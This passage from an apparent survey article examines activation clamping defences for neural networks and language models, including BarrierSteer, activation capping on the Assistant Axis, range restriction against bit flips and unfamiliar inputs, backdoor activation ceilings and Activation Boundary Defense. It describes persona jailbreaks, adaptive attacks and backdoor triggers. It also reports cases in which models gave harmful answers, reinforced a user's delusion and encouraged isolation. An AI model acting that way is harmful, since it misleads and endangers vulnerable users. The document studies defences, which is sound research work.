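|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 7 | 8.02 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 4.04 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If the previous state was inside the region, the rule puts the current one back inside, further in than the floor would. If the previous state was already outside, the rule mainly keeps the violation from growing. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one update may not bring the state into the region. By their theorem, a violation is multiplied by e^(−α) at each step, a reduction of about 1% at this strength, so halving it could take 69 steps. BarrierSteer therefore doesn't strictly satisfy premise 2, and its success can't be due simply to the state always staying inside R.

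The assumption of free movement also removes most of what makes forward invariance valuable. Invariance is hard for a car because the car has momentum and limited brakes. Software can overwrite a hidden state with any value, so a hard clamp trivially makes any region invariant at that one layer. The difficulty in a network is that it computes the next token's state afresh from the new token and the cached keys and values, instead of continuing from the corrected vector, and its later layers process each corrected state in ways that the equation ḣ = u leaves out. Tran and colleagues defend the equation as a local approximation, which the method re-estimates at every token.

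They tested the method on four model families, using 80 harmful requests held out from training. Nine of the ten attack methods were static, meaning they did not adjust to the defence. The tenth was adaptive and optimised its prompts against the defended model. The researchers used it only for evaluation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Static: no defence | Static: SaP | Static: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
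|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

SaP does much worse on Ministral and Llama 2 in these tests than in Chen and colleagues' own, but better on Qwen2. Tran and colleagues suggest the results differ because these tests used held-out requests, while some earlier evaluations included requests that were also in the training data. If that explains the two worse results, SaP's original success on those models came partly from being tested on requests used in training.

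BarrierSteer's results against static attacks are impressive, and an experiment on Gemma 2 helps explain them. The experiment compared the full method with two versions that used the same learned barrier to detect unsafe states but applied a simpler correction. Attack success was 18.2% when the correction added a fixed steering vector, 12.5% when it ablated a fixed direction, and 0% with the full method. All three versions used the same detector, so the difference comes from where the correction moves the state.

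In another test, on Qwen2, they trained a separate barrier for each of fourteen categories of harm. The model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the prompts without a defence, 4.7% on average with a single barrier and 0.9% with all fourteen merged. Using flat barriers instead of curved ones raised the merged result to 2.9%. They set κ to 0.01, which makes B about 264 lower than the average barrier value. This makes the merged region far smaller than the overlap of the fourteen separate regions, so pushing the state harder may account for some of the improvement.

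MMLU scores stayed close to the original, but Qwen2's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. It fell just as far under SaP and with BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength, so the size of the correction probably doesn't explain the drop.

The formal guarantee applies to the learned region and extends to the text only if the learned barriers capture what makes text unsafe. Tran and colleagues say they offer no worst-case guarantee. Their data cover a tiny part of the possible states, and a state that the barriers classify as safe can still lead to unsafe text, because the later layers and the choice of each word also affect the output.

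### One direction, several behaviours

Premise 1 becomes doubtful if a direction does not represent one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

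These results are a problem for anyone who limits the projection along a direction. Suppose that projections of 2, 5, 9 and 14 along one direction produced four different behaviours. A ceiling of 6 would not affect the behaviours at 2 and 5, and it would move a state at 9 down to 6, close to the value that produces a different behaviour. With Hewitt's pair of vectors, each projection could stay within its normal range while the combination produced a behaviour that neither limit was meant to cover.

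One objection is that gradient descent found artificial vectors that a network would never produce by itself. Hewitt replies that the difference between two averages in a space of thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that his experiments do not rule out that some directions behave linearly, but they show that a designer cannot assume that a direction does.

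His view has some independent support. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. If a vector works by adding a concept, the sparse-autoencoder feature for that concept should be among the vector's main components. It was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The test relies on features being labelled correctly, which isn't always the case, but such a low rate is hard to explain by labelling errors alone.

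A defender of clamps can answer that none of the three premises mentions concepts. R can be any set of states, of any shape, and nobody needs to know what its boundary means. One can check premise 3 by running the clamped network on many inputs and counting the unsafe outputs. For example, the evidence for Tran and colleagues' curved barriers is the drop in successful attacks. Hewitt himself recommends relying on strong evaluations instead of hypotheses about what directions represent.

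I think this answer succeeds, but without an explanation of why a region keeps behaviour safe, the evidence covers only inputs like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who can observe a defence can learn where it fails and adjust. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that researchers must test a classifier's defences against attackers who know them and adapt. According to the same paper, several defences for language models did well on fixed benchmarks but failed against such attackers.

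Tran and colleagues' results show that a fixed benchmark can be misleading. SaP cut the success rate of static attacks on Qwen2 from 23.9% to 5.4% but had no measurable effect on the adaptive attack. On the same model, BarrierSteer at a strength of 0.001 cut the static rate to 0.2%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 56.8% of the time. Raising the strength to 0.3 cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 1.3%, but the model then refused 70% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 28% without a defence.

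The results also vary widely between models. On Gemma 2, the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time against BarrierSteer, with a standard deviation of 23 points across repeated runs. Ablating one direction instead held the attack to 32%, but cut the model's GSM8K score from 74% to 50%. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded 1.6% of the time against BarrierSteer, only slightly less than the 2% with safety reminders added to the prompt, but the reminders made the model refuse far more harmless requests.

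Other activation-based defences have also remained partly effective against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a separate attacker against each defended model and still found fewer successful attacks. CounterSteer, which subtracts a fixed vector rather than clamping, reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. An attacker given the exact vector succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases, so the defence does not depend much on keeping the vector secret.

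CounterSteer was much weaker against attacks in which the agent takes a legitimate action but the attacker has chosen one of its details. An adaptive search succeeded on 13 of 18 samples, compared with all 18 without a defence. A model fine-tuned to resist such attacks failed on only 1 of the 18. To find out why CounterSteer was weaker here, Russinovich probed the hidden states. The probes could not detect the decision in any of the states they examined before the model began its answer, and detected it only as the model wrote the detail the attacker had chosen. Steering at that later point did not remove the behaviour either.

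## Limiting one direction: activation capping on the Assistant Axis

Activation capping sets a minimum on the hidden state's component along one direction, which confines the state to a half-space. Lu and colleagues developed it while studying which characters a chatbot can play and how its usual one relates to the others. A language model first learns to continue human text of every kind, so it can write as almost anyone. Later training teaches it to answer as one character, the helpful "Assistant". Lu and colleagues wanted to know how firmly a model stays in that character and whether capping could keep it there.

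### From 275 roles to one axis

The researchers tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle, ghost and hive. They gave each role five system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They also wrote 240 questions whose answers should depend on who is answering, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. Each model also gave 1,200 responses as itself, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one like "Respond as yourself".

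A model doesn't always take on a role when told to, so GPT-4.1 mini graded every response as full, partial or no role-play. In full role-play the model never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play it still identifies as an AI but shows some of the role's traits. Lu and colleagues discarded responses with no role-play and kept a role only if it had at least ten full or ten partial performances. They averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the response tokens, separately for each role's full and partial performances, to get the role vectors. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

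To see how the roles differ, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. On the first component, roles such as bards, ghosts and leviathans sat at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on it were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary state lay almost at the consultants' end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role, but on the next nine components it lay at least 27% of the way in.

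The Assistant Axis is the difference of means described earlier, computed separately at each layer, rather than this first component. The cosine between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the two methods found similar directions. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the component can fail, as it did in the older Llama 3.1 70B, where the model's ordinary state lay at neither end of it.

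Part of the axis exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. The researchers took the axis from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings like "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious calling less often. A floor on this direction therefore preserves a mixture of helpful human professional and AI system, rather than a single trait such as harmlessness.

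### What moves along the axis, and what follows

Steering the models along this direction changes their behaviour. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, which the models normally play while still identifying as an AI. They then asked questions like "Who are you?" while steering away from the Assistant end. All three models stopped identifying as an AI more often. Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma tended to use nonhuman names, and Llama did both equally often. When steered further, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose whatever the question.

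The same direction affects a common kind of jailbreak, in which the prompt gives the model a persona that would gladly help with something harmful. The researchers sampled 1,100 combinations of a persona and a question from an existing dataset of these prompts, covering 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without a persona and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with one. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples. Steering towards the Assistant end cut the rate of harmful answers substantially, and refusals rose only slightly because the models usually gave a harmless answer instead. For example, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators when cast as an eco-extremist.

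Some of those harmless answers are odd, though. When the steered Qwen model played a human trafficker and was asked about choosing victims, it gave what reads like advice on recruiting staff. The answer contains little a criminal could use, but it results from misinterpreting the question rather than recognising the harm.

A model can also gradually move away from its intended character during a conversation without anyone trying to make it, which is called persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. To study drift along the axis, Lu and colleagues had a second chatbot play the user in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The projection mostly stayed high during coding and writing help. It fell much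 lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, for all three models and with each of three chatbots as the user.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not behave like real ones. Some evidence from real conversations suggests that problems can appear late. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, selected because the first reply was clean and the first violation came in a later turn. Because of this selection, the number doesn't measure how common the pattern is, and the paper did not measure projections onto the Assistant Axis.

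Lu and colleagues tested whether drift affects how often a model gives harmful answers, and not only its tone. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns at different points along the axis. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions and compared the projection in the first turn with the share of harmful answers in the second. Lower projections went with a larger share of harmful answers (the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52).

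A straight-line relationship with the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in the share of harmful answers (the square of the correlation). Knowing the projection would shrink the typical error in predicting that share by only 8% to 15%. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

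For a floor, however, the overall correlation matters less than behaviour near the Assistant end, where harmful answers were very rare. This is decent support for the first premise of the safety argument, that unsafe behaviour occurs only outside the permitted region. States far from the Assistant may or may not be safe, so a floor will pull back the harmless angel role along with the harmful demon. The role prompts also changed much more than one projection, so we can't infer from the correlation what would happen if software raised the demon's projection but left the prompt's other effects in place.

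### The jailbreak test

The capping experiment tested that in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma. Lu and colleagues applied the floor at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. After searching over layers and thresholds, they chose a threshold close to the average projection of normal Assistant responses. They ran the 1,100 jailbreak prompts with and without the floor.

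The paper's text reports a fall of nearly 60% in harmful responses, whereas Anthropic's announcement reports roughly 50%. The scores for each model in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, agree with Anthropic's figure.

| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses without the floor | 83% | 65% |
| Harmful responses with the floor | 41% | 33% |
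| Relative fall | 51% | 49% |

A 60% fall would have left 40% of the harmful responses, with Qwen at 33% and Llama at 26%. Based on the scores in the table, about half remained, or about 450 of the 1,100 prompts for Qwen and 360 for Llama.

Halving the rate of harmful answers is a large effect for a limit on one direction, far larger than errors by the judge could plausibly produce. But the capped models were still at least seven times as likely to answer harmfully as the uncapped models were without a persona. The floor held at every token in the capped layers, so the remaining harmful answers all came from states that satisfied it there. They contradict the third premise, that unsafe behaviour stays outside the permitted region (here, the half-space above the threshold) once the clamp is running.

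The floor may stop too early, since about ten more layers follow the last capped one in Qwen and any of them could push the projection back down. Even so, a designer can't infer safe behaviour from the floor holding at the layers where it was applied.

Capping hardly changed the models' performance on capability benchmarks. Lu and colleagues tested the capped models on 541 problems from IFEval (instruction following), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (general knowledge), 1,000 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills. According to *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 81% to 83% and Llama's EQ-Bench score from 83.1% to 84.1%.

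Small gains like these are probably noise. With 1,000 problems and a score of 81%, the standard error is about 1.2 points. Lu and colleagues also found that switching to a faster software library for running the models lowered scores by 2% to 3%, a larger change than the floor seems to have caused. The tests can rule out a large loss on these four benchmarks, but not a loss of a point or two.

The four benchmarks also cover tasks on which the floor should have the least effect. Knowledge questions and maths problems are bounded tasks, and in the conversation experiments such tasks kept the models near the Assistant end. The floor should act most strongly on fiction, role-play and unusual voices, but the benchmarks don't measure these or refusals of harmless requests. The run-time steering method in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) left general knowledge and mathematics almost untouched, but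 raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered scores in coding and tool use. Activation capping may well do better, since steering acts on every token and a floor doesn't, but Lu and colleagues don't report testing for these side effects.

Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, scored each on jailbreaks and on the four benchmarks, and reported the scores of the combination with the best balance. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it would on fresh data. This can't matter much for the jailbreaks, because the rate fell by 42 points and the standard error of a rate near 41% on 1,100 prompts is about 1.5 points. It is a bigger concern for the claim that capping doesn't reduce capabilities, since the search favoured settings whose benchmark scores happened to be high. Lu and colleagues also added up the changes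 across benchmarks when they compared settings, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

The test was fair in one respect, because the axis came from the role-play data rather than the jailbreak prompts, so the direction itself was not fitted to the outcome. The axis's exact orientation does seem to matter. When Lu and colleagues put the floor on the first principal component instead, it was less effective against jailbreaks in both models, even though the two directions had a high cosine similarity. They do not report testing a floor along a random direction, which would have shown how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing those layers.

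The choice of jailbreaks is a more serious bias in the method's favour, because every prompt in the set works by giving the model a new persona, which is what the axis measures. An attacker could instead disguise the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or search automatically for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. The model might then give a harmful answer while still sounding like an ordinary assistant. Lu and colleagues did not test such attacks, or an attacker who knows about the floor and adapts to it.

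### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Activation capping looks most useful in long conversations. Lu and colleagues held conversations likely to bring out worrying behaviour, either themselves or with a chatbot playing the user. They then replayed each one with the same user messages and the floor switched on.

One of them began with a jailbreak that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information. Without the floor, Qwen answered a series of requests for unethical information. Its projection recovered by itself once the user started asking for ordinary explanations, and Qwen then refused a question about fake passports in half of the runs. With the floor, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or pointed to legal alternatives.

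In another conversation, the user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that the two of them were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection on the Assistant Axis fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," and then called the user a pioneer. With the floor on its projection, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way and did not reinforce the delusion.

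The conversation about isolation started with a user afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always be there. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, it promised to stay forever and never ask them to change. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped model still offered emotional support, but suggested contact with other people. Llama's conversation with a distressed user, described at the start, followed a similar course. Lu and colleagues claim only that the original replies were clearly wrong, not that the capped ones were the best possible response to someone at risk.

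The user's messages in these replays were copied from the first conversation, so they were not replies to what the capped model wrote. A user in the replay goes on praising a devotion that the model no longer shows. Lu and colleagues found that this did not seriously disrupt the conversations, but it makes the result hard to interpret. The replay might understate the benefit, because a real user whom the model had gently steered towards friends at turn 5 might never have reached the crisis at turn 20. Or the user might have noticed the cooler tone and pressed harder, rephrased or started again, and the replay can't show whether the floor would still have worked.

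The conversations were also chosen because they went badly. Language models choose words partly at random, so such a conversation might go somewhat better on a second run even without a floor. Lu and colleagues report no count of uncapped reruns for the three conversations about delusion, isolation and suicidal thoughts. The replays are good evidence that the floor can prevent this kind of harm, but they don't show how often it does.

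### Follow-up work and use

Lu and colleagues published the study at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review of that month's research, calls activation capping promising but notes that the tests covered only open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters and that side effects on a model's character remain unclear. None of the three models tested was a frontier model, and Lu and colleagues ran them without the long written reasoning that newer models produce before answering. A floor tuned on short replies might behave differently over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

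Later papers have borrowed parts of the method. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* calibrates its minimum cosine in a comparable way, and *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from 40 neutral prompts that either an assistant or a character such as Poppy, a talking dog, could plausibly answer. The second paper also adds a control that the original study lacks. Adding any vector that points partly along the axis shifts the projection a little by geometry alone, so the paper estimates this passive shift from random sparse-autoencoder features and tests whether a given feature moves the model towards a persona by more than that. Neither paper reruns the jailbreak test, and no independent replication of the 50% fall seems to have appeared by December 2026.

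*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check, though it uses a different method. It tests role-play attacks on several models, some of them not transformers. When only a refusal direction was strengthened, the attack still succeeded 38% of the time. Also suppressing a persona direction lowered this to 17.5%, and neither change was enough alone. This is consistent with the harmful answers that remained under activation capping, since a model can still fail to refuse when its persona is controlled. The persona suppression had to be constant, because a version that depended on each token's projection over-steered transformers. Lu and colleagues' correction also depended on each token's projection, yet it left benchmark scores intact. The two findings may not conflict, because the persona directions and the corrections differ.

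Lu and colleagues list making activation capping fit for production as an open problem. The public can try it in *Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026), a demo on the interpretability site Neuronpedia that runs an ordinary and a capped Llama 3.3 70B side by side, with ready-made conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud. No AI company appears to have announced a product that uses activation capping. Developers do use hidden states for safety in deployed systems, but they read them rather than limit them. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind run probes on live traffic and pass suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more compute.

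## Limiting every coordinate: hardware faults, unfamiliar inputs and jailbreaks

Activation capping limits one direction and leaves thousands of others free. An older family of methods limits every number in a layer separately, so nobody has to find a meaningful direction first. Engineers run the network on normal data and record the range of values that each unit or layer produces. When the network is in use, the software cuts off values outside that range. The permitted region is therefore a box, with limits on each coordinate.

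Researchers used this idea against hardware faults, unfamiliar inputs and backdoors before anyone tried it on jailbreaks. It suits those three problems because each tends to produce unusually large activation values.

### Bit flips

A stray particle hitting a chip can flip a bit during a calculation. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, give an example in which one flip changed the steering angle a network computed for a car from 156.58 degrees to −46.47. With Ranger, their range-restriction method, the network computed 156.91 degrees.

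Flipping a high-order bit changes a number far more than flipping a low-order one. Many operations in a network are monotone, so larger input errors tend to produce larger output errors. The flips that corrupt the final answer are therefore mostly those that cause a large initial error. Clamping the corrupted value to the top of its normal range makes the error too small to corrupt the final answer, although it doesn't restore the correct number.

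Ranger sets each activation layer's limits to the most extreme values the layer produces on 20% of the training data. It applies the same limits to some of the operations that follow, such as max-pooling, which picks the largest of several values and so should never exceed its inputs. Suppose the activation layer has a ceiling of 10, the next activation layer has a ceiling of 1,000, and a fault during pooling turns a 2 into 1,026. Limiting the pooling output reduces the faulty value to 10, whereas the next layer's ceiling alone would reduce it only to 1,000.

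The researchers flipped random bits in eight networks, thousands of times in each. Across six image classifiers, clamping reduced the average share of flips that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44%. For two steering networks, they report that the average fell from 23.76% to 2.49%, but this matches their other figures only if it includes a retrained version of one network. In the original version, the share fell from 20.42% to 7.35%. That network computes its angle with an arctangent, which makes the output very sensitive to small errors.

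None of the networks lost accuracy, because normal values almost never exceed the limits. In VGG16, an image classifier, they did so on only 5 of 50,000 test images. Tighter limits gave more protection but reduced accuracy in the retrained steering network. Lowering them from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile cut the share of flips that threw the angle off by more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%, but raised the average error in fault-free driving from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

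*FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) deals with faults in the memory that stores a network's weights. Most weights are close to zero, so a flip in a high-order bit can create a huge weight, which then produces huge activations. The method sets any activation above a threshold to zero, whereas a clamp as defined earlier would set it to the threshold. With 5 flips per 10 million bits, the classifier AlexNet's accuracy was 51.16% without protection and 69.36% with it, compared with 72.8% without faults.

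Setting a value to zero makes sense if the value is entirely an error, but it does more damage than clamping if the value was naturally large. As one would expect, VGG16 gave wrong answers when Chen, Li and Pattabiraman tried resetting values to zero, on three of the five inputs in their very small test.

A single limit for a whole layer also has to be wide enough for the layer's most active unit, so it allows large errors in less active units. *FitAct* (2021) uses finer limits and compares them with Ranger and FT-ClipAct on VGG16. Ranger stopped helping above a fault rate of 10⁻⁷ and FT-ClipAct's accuracy dropped significantly above 10⁻⁶, while FitAct kept acceptable accuracy at 10⁻⁵. The comparison put Ranger at a disadvantage because its designers assumed at most one fault per run.

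*RangeGuard* (2026) reports that a single bit flip in a critical position can significantly reduce the accuracy of the language model Llama 3.2 1B. Its method stores a short code for the range each value belongs to, so the hardware can correct errors that move a value into another range and ignore those that don't. With this protection, the model kept working at an error rate of one bit in a million. Networks that compute with small integers gain little from Ranger, because the number format already limits their values. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that Ranger's limits were the ends of the format's range in 91% of the layers tested.

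### Unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on a fixed list of objects will assign one of its labels to any image, often with high confidence. To detect images of objects not on the list, Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. All units in this layer had similar average activations on familiar images, but on unfamiliar images the averages varied widely, and a few units had very high averages. These few units feed directly into the class scores, so they make the network look confident.

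ReAct replaces each activation x in that layer with min(x, c), where c is the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images. It then computes the class scores and combines them into log Σ e^score, which is usually higher for familiar images.

The test used four sets of unfamiliar images, with the detector's cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Clamping reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted from 58.41% to 31.43%. The reduction was large for nature photographs (from 55.72% to 20.38%) and much smaller for textures (from 53.72% to 47.30%).

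| Percentile used for c | c | Unfamiliar images accepted | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | none | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 67.14% |

Ranger's limits almost never bind on normal data, whereas ReAct's best threshold cuts a tenth of all normal activations. This works because ReAct only has to affect unfamiliar images more than familiar ones. Sun and colleagues derive the average reduction for a unit whose activations, before ReLU removes the negative ones, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

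σ · φ(a) − (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − μ)/σ,

where φ is the bell curve's density and Φ the share of the distribution below a given point. If μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the average reduction is 0.04 for σ = 0.5 and 0.20 for σ = 1. Doubling the spread makes the clamp remove almost five times as much.

Clamping lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, but the software can avoid this loss by using the unclamped activations to classify images it has accepted. ReAct therefore uses the clamp to detect unfamiliar images rather than to control the output. The network still gives an unfamiliar image a wrong label, so safety depends on what the system does after rejecting the image.

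The large values seem to come partly from batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit using the mean and variance from training. Those statistics are wrong for unfamiliar images. When the researchers recomputed them on a batch of unfamiliar images, the abnormal pattern disappeared. But networks with other kinds of normalisation show a similar pattern, and ReAct helps them too, so batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

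Later methods have moved away from clipping. VRA, a baseline in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), also suppresses values below a lower bound. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports that SCALE was by then the best method for ResNet-50. SCALE multiplies all of an image's activations by a factor computed from those activations. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that a condition implied by SCALE's assumptions failed in three of four main benchmark set-ups.

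ReAct does not always improve detection. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) added it to nine existing scores on two types of network. It made the average error worse for every score on both, although it helped in some tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images. The study clipped activations before the last pooling step, unlike the original design, and this difference may partly explain the worse averages. *CORE* (2026) warns that such rules can be destructive outside the architecture they were tuned for. For example, ASH, which sets small activations to zero, falls to near chance on a vision transformer.

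### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network, usually by tampering with its training data. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies normal images correctly but assigns the target class to almost any image that contains the trigger.

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) argues that a trigger must produce unusually large values because it has to outweigh everything else in the image. The paper shows this for a linear classifier that classifies every training image with a margin of at least m, where w_s and w_t are the weight vectors for the true and target classes.

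1. For a clean image x, w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ m.
2. For the same image with a trigger v added, w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ m.
3. Adding the two gives w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2m.

The trigger alone must therefore shift the balance between the two scores by at least twice the margin.

Their defence puts a ceiling on every unit's activation, with one shared ceiling for all units in the same convolutional filter. Gradient descent lowers the ceilings as far as possible while keeping the class scores on a few clean images nearly unchanged and accuracy on them at 95% or more. The resulting limits can be much tighter than the largest activations observed. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that the network assigned to the target class in tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

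| Trigger | No defence | Ceilings from 20 clean images per class | Ceilings from 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| One pixel | 91.3 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Blended patch | 96.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.9 | 99.5 | 53.1 |

The defence fails against the chessboard trigger because it raises activations only slightly above their clean levels. The trigger still has to shift the balance of scores by 2m, but it can probably do so through small increases in many units, with each unit's activation staying below its ceiling.

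Wang, Xiang and colleagues changed how they choose the ceilings in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023). The new method searches for inputs that give each class the largest possible lead over the others, and lowers the ceilings until those leads shrink. In the same tests, chessboard attacks succeeded 26% of the time against the new method and 82% against the older one, but results varied greatly between networks. A further version also compares the network's output with and without the ceilings and flags an image if the top class's lead shrinks abnormally, which reduced the attack's success rate to 0.45%. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) extends the method to treat overfitting more generally in networks that are already trained.

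They also tested an attacker who knew the defence, controlled training, and penalised the network whenever a triggered image pushed an activation past its ceiling. At the strongest penalty, the attack succeeded 53% of the time against the ceilings alone, but the network's accuracy on clean images dropped to 78%, which might make a user suspicious. The attack succeeded 2.3% of the time against the version that compares outputs.

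### Activation Boundary Defense

A jailbreak attacks a model through text alone, leaving the hardware and weights intact. Gao and colleagues argue that jailbreaks still push the hidden state out of a recognisable region. Activation Boundary Defense is meant to push it back using the tanh clamp described earlier.

Gao and colleagues ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with 32 layers. The prompts included 20,000 harmless ones, 8,556 plainly harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreaks made with seven methods. They recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer and plotted the states using a method designed to preserve the distances between them. The harmful prompts formed a cluster, and the jailbreaks mostly lay outside it, especially in the low and middle layers. Earlier studies had disagreed about where in the network jailbreaks act, which Gao and colleagues attribute to small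 samples. Repeating one such analysis with 500 prompts of each type instead of 60 changed its conclusion.

They call the edge of the harmful cluster the "safety boundary". When a request's internal state falls inside it, the model classifies the request as harmful and refuses. The defence is therefore designed to make a disguised request register as harmful, rather than to make its state resemble those from harmless text.

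To estimate how far away the boundary is, they added a random shift of length r to the hidden states of harmful prompts. Without a shift, the model refused more than 99% of the prompts. In the first layer, refusals fell sharply when r was between about 10 and 20. In deeper layers, the sharpest fall came at larger values of r, which they interpret as a wider boundary. However, residual stream vectors tend to be longer in deeper layers, so the same shift is smaller relative to them.

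Refusals may also fall because the shift disrupts the model. Gao and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an", and otherwise as a failure of the defence. They would therefore count gibberish as a failure, and a harmful answer beginning "As an expert" as a refusal.

The next step is to turn this boundary into limits on coordinates. They pooled all the coordinates of a layer and found a distribution close to a normal curve with the same mean and spread. (The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, stayed below 0.09 in every layer.) They took this as support for clamping symmetrically around one mean per layer. But a pooled distribution reveals little about any single coordinate. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, one whose value is always far from the others makes up only 0.02% of the pool. The curve would look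 just as normal, but the clamp would treat that coordinate as an outlier on every prompt.

An automatic search then chose which layers to clamp, the two tanh settings for each and the share of coordinates to include. It maximised

0.8 × (share of attacks refused) + 0.2 × (share of layers left alone),

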